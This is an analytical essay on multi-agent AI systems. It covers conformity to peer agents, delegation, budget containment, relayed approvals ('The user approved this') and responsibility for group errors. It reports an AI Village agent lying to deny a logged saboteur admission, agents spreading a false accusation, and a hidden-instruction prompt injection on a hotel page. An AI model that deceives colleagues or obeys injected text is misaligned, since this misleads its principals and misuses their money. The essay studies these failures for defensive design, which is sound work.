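In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) expect two problems when one AI agent delegates to another. A capable coordinator may overestimate a subagent and give it a task that is too hard. The subagent may then accept it without objecting, because its training favours following instructions and pleasing whoever gives them.

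They also borrow from organisation theory the zone of indifference, the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. They argue that for current agents, the zone covers nearly everything that doesn't break a firm safety rule or system instruction. A wide zone does more damage when a task passes through several agents. If a traveller asks for an easy journey, the coordinator may turn this into "shortest total time", and the flight agent may then buy a ticket with a very tight connection. Both agents have followed the rules without checking what the traveller meant.

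Tomašev and colleagues propose that an agent should stop and question a request that is permitted but ambiguous, which they call "dynamic cognitive friction". It is hard to decide how often an agent should do this, since a flight-booking agent that questions every instruction won't book any flights.

Both ideas mainly concern obedience, but they also affect deference when a coordinator takes a subagent's silence for agreement or the subagent treats rank as evidence. In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) tested whether rank influences what models answer. Four small models answered questions, saw replies from six simulated colleagues, and answered again. When the colleagues were split, the models abandoned 20.6% of their right answers if one colleague had a title such as "team leader", compared with 15.6% if none did. They also corrected a slightly smaller share of their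 wrong answers.

When more of their colleagues had titles, models moved further towards the answer those colleagues gave, by about 30 percentage points when it was right and 28 when it was wrong. But each extra title also meant one more colleague giving that answer, so part of the increase must come from how many colleagues gave it rather than from their rank.

### Giving up a right answer

Models often abandon right answers when other agents disagree. In Wynn, Satija and Hadfield's *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), groups of three small models discussed questions for two rounds. On common-sense questions, discussion made every group less accurate. On exam questions, the accuracy of a group with one GPT-4o-mini agent and two weaker Mistral agents fell from 65.8% to 58.8%, though that of a group with three different models rose from 57.8% to 63.4%. Overall, more answers changed from right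 to wrong than from wrong to right. An agent was most likely to give up a right answer when no other agent shared it.

Larger tests have used scripted colleagues. Hussain and Nielbo (2026), in *Conformity Mitigations in Large Language Models Lie on a Single Resistance–Receptivity Frontier*, told 23 models that four others had all chosen the same wrong answer. Of the questions they had answered correctly alone, the models switched to the wrong answer on 22.8% of exam questions, 54.8% of hard science questions and 71.0% of questions about obscure facts. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, but even among answers that a model had kept when one colleague disagreed, 14.7% changed on exam questions and 34.4% on science questions. Model size made no measurable difference, but models that knew a subject better switched less often.

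An agent is sometimes right to defer. Suppose an agent that is right with probability 0.7 on yes-or-no questions disagrees with four equally good, independent agents. The chance that it is right is then only about 7%, so it should defer. If the four are copies that always make the same errors, they count as one, and the chance is 50%. The models in Hussain and Nielbo's test answered only 9.4% of the obscure questions correctly alone, so following a unanimous group on those questions is sensible. These experiments show a fault only if models follow wrong agents as readily as right ones, or don't consider whether the other agents are independent.

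Qu and colleagues found that when the other agents were unanimously wrong, models abandoned 62.9% of their right answers, up from 15.6% when the others were split. When the others were unanimously right, models corrected 51.5% of their wrong answers, a smaller rise from 32.7%. These figures probably exaggerate the difference between the two effects. In the split group, three agents supported the right answer and only one supported each wrong answer, so the baseline already favoured the right answer. The questions a model first got wrong were also likely to be harder.

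Irrelevant facts about colleagues also affect whether a model defers to them, much as model names swayed the elections for a representative. In *LLMs Trust Their Own*, Soffer, Shwartz-Ziv and Shani (2026) had 12 models face seven colleagues who all gave the same wrong answer. The models adopted that answer 13.3% of the time when the colleagues had no labels, 16.7% when labels placed them in the model's own group, and 7.6% when labels placed them in another group. A meaningless split into blue and green had the largest effect, with models following the other colour only 4.2% of the time. Discounting the other colour improved answers here because the majority was wrong, but it would also lead models to ignore a majority that was right.

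A group can do more damage if it also supplies false evidence. In Xu, An and colleagues' *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), 13 models answered questions alone and then joined groups that did this. In one version, the first agent gave a wrong answer, a second invented supporting details, a third agreed, a fourth posed as an expert, and a fifth expressed doubt and then let the others convince it. This made GPT-5 give up 31.0% of its right answers and Claude 3.5 Haiku 63.7%.

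Xu and colleagues also tested whether the error lasted by later questioning the model with only a summary of the conversation as background. After a discussion without special roles, GPT-5's share of lost answers fell from 27.4% to 3.0%, but Claude 3.5 Haiku's fell only from 53.3% to 49.4%. Agents that work from notes can therefore carry a group's mistake into later tasks. Groups with special roles became less persuasive beyond six agents, possibly because so much coordinated agreement looked suspicious.

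### A denial, and a check that went in a circle

The AI Village's agents once deferred to a colleague whose claim contradicted their own records. According to Kozobarich, they were building a game together, and each day a secret roll of a virtual die could make an agent a saboteur, who had to sneak a reference to an egg into the code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 admitted to being a saboteur in a routine progress update. Claude Opus 4.5 pointed this out, and Sonnet 4.5 denied it.

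Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the chat log with timestamps. Sonnet 4.5 replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat. Some agents couldn't find the message and began to doubt that it existed. Opus 4.5 had been right, but it apologised for "amplifying unverified information." By the end of the day, the group had lost confidence in an accurate log.

None of the grounds for deference applied. Sonnet 4.5 had no better evidence about the chat than the log, and as a saboteur it had a reason to lie. Its confident tone may not be why the others believed it. In Hussain and Nielbo's experiment, wrong colleagues persuaded models less often when they sounded certain than when they simply gave an answer. But Sonnet 4.5 also offered an explanation, which drew on a real difference between private memory and public chat. An agent that had opened the log would have seen that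 the explanation didn't fit.

Two agents can also confirm each other's conclusion without checking anything new. In Shapira, Wendler and colleagues' *Agents of Chaos* (2026), agents named Doug and Mira worked for an owner called Andy and talked to him on Discord. A researcher emailed both, claiming to be the real Andy and warning that an impostor had taken over his Discord and email accounts. Both agents dismissed the email as a trick. They messaged the Discord account to ask whether Andy still controlled it, and took the reply that he did as proof. One then congratulated the other on also catching the trick, calling it "good redundancy."

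The agents were right, but an impostor in control of the account would have given the same answer. Their agreement added nothing because both relied on that account. A second check would have helped if it had used another route, such as a phone number Andy had given them beforehand.

Doug and Mira did better when one of them had information the other lacked. When a researcher asked both to move a file, Doug refused and Mira complied. They later compared notes, and Doug pointed out that the researcher had chatted with each of them about research before asking for access to files. Mira accepted this and decided to stop complying with such requests. It was reasonable for Mira to learn from Doug here, because Doug gave a reason that Mira could check against its own conversation.

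Sharing warnings is safe only if their source is reliable. In a later test, a researcher posing as an agent's owner told the agent that a certain person was planning violence. The agent emailed the false accusation to its contacts within minutes.

### Remedies for giving way too easily

Collecting the agents' private answers before they talk preserves a record, but it doesn't stop them from giving way. In nearly all these experiments, the models switched answers even though they had already answered alone.

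Xu and colleagues required an agent to settle on its own answer, compare the group's claims with it, and justify any change. When the group's members had special roles, this cut the share of right answers that GPT-4o gave up under the group's influence from 56.0% to 17.0%. Telling it to analyse how the others were trying to persuade it cut the share to 25.2%.

An agent that rarely switches its answer may also be ignoring good corrections. When Xu and colleagues trained a small Llama model only to resist influence from other agents, it switched to a wrong answer on 38.5% of the questions it had first got right, even though all the other agents supported the right answer. Adding examples of useful correction to the training cut this to 1.1%, and the model remained much harder to mislead than it was before training.

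Hussain and Nielbo measured both effects for six remedies. The table shows four of them, with changes in percentage points on exam questions.

| Remedy | Right answers kept against wrong colleagues | Wrong answers corrected by right colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocate | +1.5 | −3.7 |
| Required reason for changing | +4.9 | −10.7 |
| Reflection before the final answer | +7.9 | −15.3 |
| Step-by-step reasoning first | +2.6 | +2.2 |

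Reflection, for example, is worth using only if agents face unanimous wrong colleagues about twice as often as they need correction from right ones. Step-by-step reasoning was the only remedy without this trade-off, though its average gains were within the margin of error. The gains were clearer in subjects such as mathematics, where a model can work out the answer (7.2 points in keeping right answers and 9.6 in correcting wrong ones), but there was no clear gain where the model just had to know a fact. In Soffer and colleagues' experiment, reasoning halved the rate of following a wrong majority, from 13.3% to 6.7%, and removed most of the effect of group labels. But Qu and colleagues found that reasoning also made their small models less willing to accept correction, perhaps because the models kept following their own earlier reasoning. Wynn and colleagues tried promising a reward for correct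 answers, but it didn't help.

The evidence on dissenters is mixed. In Hussain and Nielbo's test, one colleague with the right answer lowered the rate of switching on exam questions from 22.8% to 15.3%. A devil's advocate did little because it gave a second wrong answer, so disagreement alone doesn't seem to help. Soffer and colleagues found that a correct dissenter from the majority's own group made no difference. When the majority belonged to the model's group and the dissenter didn't, the model followed the majority 21.4% of the time, compared with 16.7% without a dissenter. This is another reason to hide labels that have nothing to do with the question.

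A builder could protect a dissenting agent by blocking a purchase until another agent answers the objection with a source. A link to the airport's walking times would let the ticket purchase go ahead, but two more approvals wouldn't. None of these experiments tested such a rule, but Hussain and Nielbo expect that looking something up would help where reasoning can't, because it gives an agent evidence that doesn't come from the other agents.

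## Passing tasks and authority from agent to agent

An agent that delegates, unlike one that defers, hands over a task and some authority to carry it out. When the coordinator asks the hotel agent to find a room and spend up to $750 on it, the hotel agent gets the authority to choose the room and pay for it with the traveller's money.

In *Towards a theory of delegation for agent-based systems* (1998), Cristiano Castelfranchi and Rino Falcone used a broader definition, in which one agent delegates to another when it needs the other's action and builds that action into its own plan, whether the other agent has agreed to this or knows nothing about it. If the hotel agent always posts its prices by noon and the coordinator plans around that, the coordinator has delegated in this weak sense without handing over any authority. They also distinguished closed delegation, in which the delegate carries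 out a fully specified task ("Buy seat 14A on the 9:40 flight for $880"), from open delegation, in which it gets a goal ("Get the traveller there by noon for under $900") and works out the steps.

Tomašev and colleagues use "delegation" more narrowly, to mean handing over responsibility and authority along with the work. Splitting a task is only planning, so a coordinator that lists "flight" and "hotel" as separate steps and then does both itself has delegated nothing. Calling a tool isn't delegation either. A payment service, for example, just moves the amount specified. The distinction is less clear when the tool runs on its own language model. A map service that answers "25 minutes" is still a tool, but it becomes a delegate if it is also allowed to rebook the connection when the walk looks too long.

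Delegating and deferring can also happen separately. The coordinator can let the hotel agent choose the room while expecting a poor choice, or it can adopt the hotel agent's opinion and make the booking itself.

### Which tasks to hand over

Tomašev and colleagues propose that a task's properties should determine whether an agent hands it over, to whom, and under what supervision. Six of the eleven properties they list are complexity, uncertainty, duration, cost, required resources and constraints on how to do the task. The other five bear most directly on authority.

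| Property | What it measures | Effect on delegation |
|---|---|---|
| Criticality | How much harm a failure would do | Critical tasks need narrower permissions and more oversight |
| Verifiability | How easily someone can check the result | Tasks that are hard to check need a trusted delegate or expensive supervision |
| Reversibility | Whether anyone can undo the effects | Irreversible tasks need stricter limits |
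| Contextuality | How much background the task requires, some of it private | Tasks that need little background can go to less trusted agents |
| Subjectivity | How far success is a matter of taste | A person has to supply the preferences and give feedback |

Looking up the walk between two gates is easy to check, harmless to repeat, and requires no information about the traveller, so the coordinator could give that task to almost any agent. Buying a non-refundable room costs hundreds of dollars, uses the traveller's card details and can't be undone. The receipt makes the purchase easy to verify, but only after the money has gone, and checking an irreversible task is useful only before an agent does it.

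The framework also includes a rule called "contract-first decomposition", under which an agent delegates a task only if someone can verify the result precisely. Otherwise, the agent keeps splitting the task until the available checks can verify each piece. This works well for software, where each piece can have its own tests. It works less well for finding a hotel the traveller will like. The coordinator could split that task into checks on price, distance from the station and average rating, but the traveller could still hate a hotel that passes all three.

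Negotiating and checking also cost something, so Tomašev and colleagues accept that short, predictable tasks with low stakes should skip most of this procedure.

### Assigning, monitoring and reassigning

Tomašev and colleagues prefer that agents find delegates through markets, where agents bid for advertised tasks and present certificates of their skills. They doubt that a central registry of agents and their records would work at the scale of the internet. The two sides would agree in advance on the delegate's role, how much freedom it has and how often it reports. The contract would also protect the delegate, for example by compensating it if the other side cancels. A coordinator that always uses the same hotel agent doesn't need a market, but it could still settle the role, limits and reports beforehand.

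Monitoring can cover just the result, or the steps along the way as well. It is hardest in a delegation chain, the sequence of hand-overs from the principal to the agent that does the task. Suppose the coordinator hires a travel company's hotel agent, which passes the search to a third agent that the coordinator has no contact with. The hotel agent would check the third agent's work and send the coordinator a signed report, and the coordinator would monitor how well the hotel agent does this checking. But if the hotel agent chose a poor subcontractor, it has a reason to hide that, and a signature shows only who wrote the report. Tomašev and colleagues suggest having an outside party certify the hotel agent's monitoring, but the coordinator would then have to trust the certifier.

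A delegating agent may need to change its arrangements when the principal changes the request, a price jumps, or a delegate overspends, fails a check or stops responding. Its response should depend largely on whether the task is reversible. If a search fails, the delegating agent can give it to another agent. If an irreversible, critical task fails, the delegating agent should stop the work or bring in a person. Before it reassigns a purchase, it should check for a recent payment, as a deputy should when it takes over. Some developer tools already make reassignment possible. OpenAI's *Multi agent*, for example, describes a system in which the main agent can message its subagents, wait for them or interrupt them. The framework adds guidance on when to do so.

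The framework is a proposal based on organisation theory and security practice, not on experiments. The experiments on coordinators support some of its concerns but do not test its remedies. For example, the altered orders in Yang and Shi's customer-service team are a reason to specify tasks carefully, but that experiment did not include contract-first decomposition or signed reports.

### No agent can pass on more than it holds

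If the traveller allows the coordinator to book hotels but not to read email, the coordinator can't allow the hotel agent to read email. This is the containment rule: an agent's authority must lie within the authority of whoever delegated to it. If A₀ is what the traveller grants and Aₙ is what the last agent in the chain holds, then

Aₙ ⊆ Aₙ₋₁ ⊆ … ⊆ A₁ ⊆ A₀

Tomašev and colleagues go further and say that an agent should pass on only the authority the subtask requires, so that an attacker who takes over an agent at the end of the chain gets very little authority. They also want permissions to cover particular operations, such as reading certain rows of a database, rather than whole tools.

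A chain of agents can satisfy the basic rule of containment without narrowing authority. According to OpenAI's *Multi-agent*, a guide for developers, subagents started through one of the company's interfaces share the model and tools of the original request. No subagent holds more authority than the main agent, but if the main agent has a payment tool, so does a subagent that only has to read a map.

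Holding authority is also different from being allowed to pass it on. The flight agent may be good at buying tickets but bad at judging which other agents to trust with a card. Tomašev and colleagues therefore suggest separate permissions for what an agent may grant to others. An outside verifier would approve a transfer if the agent isn't competent to judge it.

Containment doesn't stop an agent from misusing the authority it properly has. A hotel's web page could contain hidden instructions for visiting agents to book the most expensive suite. If the agent booking the hotel follows them and the suite costs less than its spending limit, it has stayed within its authority. Security researchers call an agent in this position a confused deputy.

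### Why containment fails for budgets

The $1,620 trip complied with the containment rule because the two agents' limits, $900 and $750, were each below $1,500, even though they totaled $1,650. The coordinator could have given ten agents $900 each without breaking the rule.

The rule fails because it compares each grant with what the coordinator holds and ignores the other grants. That is fine for permission to read the traveller's calendar, since one agent's reading doesn't limit another's. The problem arises with things that get used up, such as money, a single-use discount code or a capped number of emails. It also arises with an instruction to book one room, since two agents could each book one.

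For anything that gets used up, the limits an agent hands out may not add up to more than what remains. A new limit L must satisfy

L ≤ B − S − U

where B is the agent's own budget, S is the amount already spent and U is the unspent part of the limits it has already handed out. The coordinator starts with $1,500. After it gives the flight agent $900, it has $600 left to give. The flight agent pays $880 and returns the other $20, so the hotel agent can get at most $620. The $740 room is now out of reach, and the team has to find a cheaper one or ask the traveller for another $120.

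The rule also works along a chain. If each agent's own purchases plus the limits it gives its subagents stay within its own limit, the whole team stays within the traveller's $1,500. An agent with no subagents can spend at most its limit, so the agent above it and all its subagents together can spend at most that agent's limit. The same reasoning applies at each level up to the top.

Fixed shares can leave money with an agent that doesn't need it. If the flight costs only $600 and a good room costs $700, the total budget covers the trip, but a hotel agent with a $600 limit can't book the room until the flight agent returns what it didn't spend. A shared balance avoids this. Both agents draw on the same $1,500, and ordinary software approves each purchase. The software must check the balance and set the money aside in a single step. Otherwise both agents could see $1,500 available at the same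 moment and both buy. A shared balance also lets the first agent to buy leave too little for the other. For example, a flight agent could spend $1,400 without exceeding the total, leaving only $100 for the hotel. Combining the shared balance with a ceiling for each agent deals with both the unused money and the risk of one agent taking too much.

The original failure can easily fall outside a security model. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026) lists an agent that spends beyond its assigned budget as a threat. On the $1,620 trip, the mistake was in the assignment, and neither purchasing agent exceeded its budget.

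Permissions can also be harmful in combination even when nothing gets used up. Suppose one agent is allowed to read the traveller's passport number and another is allowed to post to a public forum. Neither can leak the number alone, but they can if they talk to each other. Adding up limits doesn't prevent this, so a builder has to consider which agents can exchange information.

### Conditions, depth and several approvers

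A delegation can depend on conditions. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) treat it as a contract whose terms a computer evaluates each time the agent acts. Their examples include a delegation that expires in ten seconds, one that is valid only on secure hardware, and one in which an employee lets an agent read her mailbox only while it operates inside the company's network. The timing of the check is important because a room may be refundable when the coordinator delegates the booking but non-refundable when the hotel agent pays.

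Software can check a time, a price or a refund deadline more easily than a condition like "if the hotel seems quiet", which requires judgment. If the hotel agent makes that judgment, it decides whether the condition on its own authority is met.

A delegation can also have a maximum depth. If the traveller gives the coordinator a depth of 1, the coordinator can pass the booking to the hotel agent. The hotel agent then has a depth of 0 and can't pass the booking on. The certificates that secure websites use a similar counter to limit how many certificate authorities can follow one another in a chain. Depth limits keep chains short, but they don't limit how many agents the coordinator can delegate to directly. The hotel agent could also get around its limit by asking an outside agent which room to take and booking whatever it recommends, because the hotel agent would formally still be making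 the decision.

Tomašev and colleagues propose stopping points in long delegation chains instead of a fixed limit on depth. At each point, an agent must either take responsibility for everything that happens further down the chain or halt and ask the principal to renew its authority.

Some delegations take effect only when several parties approve. A business trip might require approval from both the traveller and the employer, who each have some authority over it. A builder might also require two of the three reviewing agents to approve a purchase before the flight agent can pay. The reviewing agents have no authority to spend money, so they can block a purchase by withholding approval, but their approval can't replace the traveller's permission. Everyone must also approve the same thing. If one reviewing agent approves a room for $600 and another approves it after the price has risen to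 $740, they haven't jointly approved either price.

A principal can also withdraw authority. In the theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, Ferreira (2026) separates an agent's mandate, its authority to act for a principal, from its ownership, which includes the power to shut it down. The traveller can withdraw the hotel agent's mandate even though a travel company owns the agent and keeps it running for other customers. For withdrawal to work along a chain of agents, cancelling the coordinator's authority must also cancel any authority it passed on. Ibrahim and Li's design makes this possible because it evaluates the delegations again at each request instead of relying on an earlier permission.

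### How an outsider can check a chain

When the hotel agent asks a hotel for a room, the hotel has only the agent's word that the request is on behalf of a traveller. Digital signatures can provide better evidence. Each party signs messages with its private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Ramil and colleagues describe three roles: an issuer signs a claim about somebody, a holder keeps the signed claim, called a credential, and a verifier checks it.

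In the booking team, the traveller's phone could issue the coordinator a credential for the trip, with a limit of $1,500 and a depth of 1. The coordinator could then issue the hotel agent a credential for one room, with a limit of $620, expiring at midnight. The hotel agent would send both credentials to the hotel with a booking request signed with its own key. The hotel's software would check five things:

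1. The traveller's key signed the first credential.
2. The first credential names the coordinator's key, and that key signed the second.
3. The second credential stays within the first, including its depth.
4. The second credential names the hotel agent's key, and that key signed the request, which fits the limit.
5. Both credentials are still valid, and nobody has withdrawn them.

The hotel can do all this without contacting the coordinator. But it can't check the budget rule this way, because it sees only its own chain. If the coordinator gave the flight and hotel agents credentials for $900 each, the airline and the hotel would both find them valid. Only something that tracks all the spending, such as a payment account with a hard limit of $1,500, can catch the problem.

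A valid chain also doesn't prove that the traveller understood what they signed, or that the agent using the key is working properly. Ramil and colleagues worry that someone could register a well-behaved agent and then secretly replace its model. They propose tying an agent's identity to its keys, its human principal, a fingerprint of its model and measurements of its behaviour. This might reveal a swapped model, but it would help less when an unchanged model reads a malicious web page.

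Much software uses OAuth, a standard that lets one application use a person's account at another without getting the password. The person approves a list of permitted actions, and the application receives a token, a piece of data that it presents with each request. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025), South, Marro and colleagues proposed extending this to agents. A service would receive one token that identifies the user, another that identifies the agent, and a third in which the user authorises that agent for a particular purpose. Companies could keep their existing login systems.

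Ibrahim and Li argue that OAuth doesn't suit longer chains of delegation. A token's contents are fixed once a server issues it, but an agent's situation changes, and the agent may try actions nobody thought to list. If a coding agent delegates to a ticketing agent, the system needs tokens nested inside tokens. A 2020 extension to OAuth makes this possible by letting a token record the earlier agents in a chain, but under the standard, services shouldn't base access decisions on that record.

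Ibrahim and Li's alternative is a graph that links people, agents and resources by relations such as "owns" and "delegated to". When an agent asks to edit a document, the software looks for a valid chain of delegation whose conditions hold at that moment. The agent also needs permission under the organisation's existing rules, so the new layer can restrict access but can't extend it. Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs of correctness and measurements of how much it slows access checks in large artificial datasets, but this evidence doesn't show whether people would set sensible conditions.

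The agent protocols now in use cover parts of this. The Model Context Protocol connects agents to tools and data, and Ibrahim and Li note that it requires a newer version of OAuth, which is more secure but handles delegation the same way. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, comes closest to the booking example. Users sign "mandates" for purchases, approving the exact items and price if they are present, or setting conditions in advance, such as a maximum price, if the agent will buy something later.

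### "The user approved this"

Suppose the hotel agent has a limit of $620 and finds a non-refundable room for $740. It reports this to the coordinator, which replies, "The user approved this." The hotel agent can't see the coordinator's conversation with the traveller. Should it book the room?

This is a relayed approval, one agent's report to another that a person has given permission. If the coordinator already had authority to allow a $740 room, it could raise the limit without mentioning the traveller. The sentence matters only when the coordinator lacks that authority. If the hotel agent treats the sentence as permission, the coordinator can pass on any authority by saying that the traveller granted it, and the containment rule no longer restricts anything.

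However, people do change their minds during a task, and the coordinator may be the only agent in contact with the traveller, so a hotel agent that rejected every relayed approval could end up rejecting all the genuine ones too.

The coordinator can also be wrong without lying. The traveller may have written "sounds good" about a hotel near the station before anyone mentioned that the room was non-refundable. The traveller may have approved the booking an hour ago, when the price was $600. Or the coordinator may have taken the traveller's silence for approval, as Claude Opus 4.7 did with a colleague's silence in the AI Village.

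*Claude's Constitution* sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. It uses "principal" for anyone whose instructions Claude should give weight to, including the businesses that build products on Claude (operators) and the people who use those products (users). A Claude model that directs Claude subagents acts as their operator, their user or both, and it should treat what they send back as information, not instructions. So "The user approved this" is only a report when the hotel agent sends it to the coordinator, but when the coordinator sends it to the hotel agent, it comes from an agent that the hotel agent should normally obey.

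The coordinator can be entitled to give instructions without being a reliable source on what the traveller said. The constitution covers a similar case, in which text in the user's turn supposedly comes from the operator or Anthropic. Without verification, Claude should be wary of giving that text more than user-level trust. It can be less wary if the text is a request for more caution, since Claude would follow that request from the user anyway. Anthropic also doesn't let operators grant users more trust than operators have themselves.

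If the same reasoning applies to the booking team, the hotel agent should trust the coordinator's message only as much as it trusts the coordinator, even when the message reports the words of somebody with more authority. The coordinator could lower the limit or cancel the search itself, but couldn't raise the limit beyond its own authority by mentioning the traveller. The cautious option isn't always obvious, though. Acting on "The user wants to cancel" seems safe before the booking but could cost $740 afterwards.

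In the 2025 editions of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, instructions inside tool outputs and quoted text have no authority by default, though a user or developer can explicitly grant them some. Under that rule, a lot depends on how the builder connects the agents. If the coordinator's message reaches the hotel agent as tool output, it is information to consider. If it arrives in the place reserved for the user, the model may treat it as the user's own instruction, even though no person wrote it. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that the Spec's preamble should help when it is unclear how to apply the rules, but such general guidance is unlikely to settle whether a traveller agreed to a particular room.

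Treating the message as a claim to verify is safer, but verification has a price. The constitution includes checking in more than necessary on simple tasks among the faults Claude should avoid. Tomašev and colleagues warn that people who receive too many requests for confirmation may start approving them without looking. A builder could weigh the two costs. If q is the probability that the reported approval is false or doesn't cover the purchase, L is the loss in that case and c is the cost of checking, then checking is worthwhile when

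q × L > c

With a 3% chance of error and a $740 non-refundable room, the expected loss is $22.20, which is probably enough to justify a short message to the traveller. If the room is refundable until the day before, the expected loss is close to zero, so the hotel agent can book it and let the traveller object. The 3% is invented, and a builder would have trouble estimating the real figure. That figure would also rise as attackers discovered that the phrase worked and started using it.

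The hotel agent has to check with the traveller, or against a record of what they wrote, without relying on the coordinator. If asked whether it is sure, the coordinator only repeats its claim. It could forward the traveller's exact message, but a model can alter text as it copies it. A log kept by ordinary software is better, if the hotel agent can read it and the traveller's words mention the price and the refund terms. A signed approval for that room at that price would be better still, and the hotel could check it too.

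A builder can make most of these checks automatic. The payment tool could refuse any purchase above $620 unless it receives approval directly from the traveller's phone. The hotel agent then wouldn't have to decide whether to believe the coordinator when it writes "the user approved this". If the traveller doesn't answer before the offer expires, the team loses the $740 room, and the hotel agent can book a refundable one within its limit instead.

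## Who is responsible for what the group says and does

Suppose the traveller is taking a colleague and needs two rooms for the nights of 12 and 13 March. The coordinator tells the hotel agent to book 21 and 22 March. The hotel agent stays within its limit and pays $600 for two non-refundable rooms, and nobody notices the mistake until the two guests arrive at the hotel. A good record of the delegation would show which message had the wrong dates, but not who is responsible for the mistake.

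A party can be causally, morally or legally responsible. The coordinator is causally responsible because the hotel agent would have booked the right nights if it had received the right dates. The hotel agent is causally responsible too, because its payment also caused the loss, although it followed its instructions exactly. A party is morally responsible if it deserves blame, and legally responsible if a court would make it pay. Someone is often responsible in one of these senses but not another. An employer may have to pay for an accident caused by a driver it had every reason to trust, and a friend who carelessly passes on the wrong dates may deserve blame without owing anyone money.

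### The responsibility gap

In 2004 Andreas Matthias argued that machines that learn create a "responsibility gap". As *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) summarises it, manufacturers traditionally answer for defects in their products, but they can't foresee what an autonomous machine will do, so society has to either ban the machine or accept that no one is responsible for its actions. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes Matthias's reason, which is that "nobody has enough control over the machine's actions" to take responsibility for them.

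Applied to a group of agents, the argument goes like this:

1. Someone is responsible for an act only if they had adequate control over it and adequate knowledge of it.
2. No person had both over what the group did.
3. The agents can't bear responsibility themselves.
4. So no one is responsible for what the group did.

The hotel booking seems to fit. The traveller gave the right dates and had no contact with the hotel agent. The people who built the team never saw the dates, and neither did anyone at the travel company that runs the hotel agent.

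The premise about control and knowledge is easy to read too strictly. Someone who lets an aggressive dog off its lead can be responsible for a bite because they controlled the lead, even though they couldn't control whether the dog would bite or know whom it would bite. Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) point out in *Law at the Speed of AI* that courts similarly ask whether someone could foresee the kind of harm, rather than exactly how it would happen. A builder who knows that models sometimes miscopy numbers knows enough to guard against wrong dates, even if it couldn't have predicted 21 March.

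People chose to deploy the agents, and the claim that no person had control leaves out that choice. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) discusses a reply by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, who argues that AI agents act in partnership with people. The people are like an adult who robs a shop with a child. The adult bears most or all of the responsibility, even if the child holds the gun. The argument applies to developers as well as users, because developers design and supervise their agents. In the case of the booking team, a traveller who doesn't know that the hotel agent exists is hardly supervising it, so by this argument the companies are mostly responsible.

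Someone who believes there is a responsibility gap could answer that deploying the agents makes a company responsible for taking a risk, but not for these particular rooms. If the company had tested the team thoroughly and added a check on the dates, and the error still got through, blaming the company would seem unfair. But when a careful surgeon loses a patient, people usually call it bad luck rather than a troubling gap, and ask who should bear the loss. The gap is more disturbing when the agents' behaviour looks like wrongdoing. When the AI Village's agents told charities that Heifer was using their tool, it looked more like a lie than an accident, which makes it harder to accept that nobody did anything wrong.

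List tentatively challenges the premise that AI agents can't bear responsibility. If a company can be responsible for what it does, perhaps some AI systems can be too, provided they meet conditions much like those for group agents. For high-stakes uses, List would allow autonomous systems only if they can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed to take over liability for them.

Today's booking agents probably don't qualify as responsible, and treating them as if they did wouldn't achieve much. The hotel agent has no money to pay the traveller back. A fine can change how a company behaves because it affects people there who care about money, but the hotel agent isn't made up of people. Giving it its own money and training it to protect that money would give it a reason to put its finances before the traveller's. The companies might also welcome the chance to blame the AI system instead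 of accepting responsibility themselves.

The conclusion also doesn't quite follow from the premises, because a group of people may together have the control that each of them lacks. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) notes that some writers use "responsibility gap" for cases where a group is responsible for an outcome but none of its members is.

Voting can produce such gaps. The three reviewing agents described earlier judged the budget and the company policy separately. If the team votes on each condition, it books the trip, although two of the three agents were against booking. Suppose three people had voted this way and the trip turned out to break the policy. Reviewer A wanted to book but couldn't have done it alone. Reviewer B was right about the policy but supplied a vote that the booking needed. Reviewer C misread the policy but opposed the booking. According to *Higher-Order Responsibility*,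 Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees proved that a procedure of this kind can avoid both gaps and "fragmentation" only if a single member decides everything. Fragmentation means, roughly, that different members are responsible for different features of the outcome. With AI agents, whoever built the team is another obvious candidate for responsibility, because they chose the voting rule.

### Many hands and a convenient supervisor

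In a responsibility gap, nobody meets the conditions for responsibility, whereas in the problem of many hands, several people partly meet them and each can blame the others. Dennis Thompson described the problem of many hands in a 1980 article on public officials, and Helen Nissenbaum later applied it to computing. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, finds the same problem with AI agents, where those involved include the companies that design an agent and its parts, the companies that offer it to others, and its users.

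In the hotel case, the company that trained the coordinator's model knew that the model sometimes gets details wrong. The team's builder let the model retype the dates, although ordinary code could have copied them. The travel company let its agent buy non-refundable rooms without asking to see the flight booking. Each omission was small, and fixing any one of them might have prevented the loss. When many parties contribute to a harm, it is hard to hold any one of them responsible, which is known as the problem of many hands. Kolt cites research suggesting that firms may deliberately create this problem in AI supply chains.

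Blame can also fall on one person who could have done very little to prevent the mistake. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Suppose the traveller's employer has a travel manager supervise all AI bookings. The manager has forty to approve before lunch and sees one line for each, such as "Two rooms, two nights, $600." The records will show that the manager approved the wrong dates, although the summary included no dates.

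The gap argument's first premise, that responsibility requires knowledge and control, explains why blaming the manager is unfair. A manager who couldn't have noticed the error, or couldn't have refused the booking, lacked one or the other. The employer and the builder are better candidates for blame because they chose what the manager would see and how much time there would be to look at it.

### Acting within authority

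For centuries, courts have dealt with people who act through others. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006) is the standard summary of the rules in the United States. Agency begins when one person, the principal, shows that another may act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the other person consents. Here, "legal agent" means a person or organisation that acts for a principal in this way, while "agent" alone still means an AI system. If a human travel agent with authority buys a ticket for a client, the contract is between the client and the airline.

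A legal agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal wants, based on what the principal has said or done. Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, give the example of an assistant who receives an urgent document at 3 p.m. that must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The assistant chooses a courier that charges $150, although two others charge $100 and $75. The boss never mentioned price, but the choice was probably within the assistant's implied authority, because a reasonable person in a hurry could have made it.

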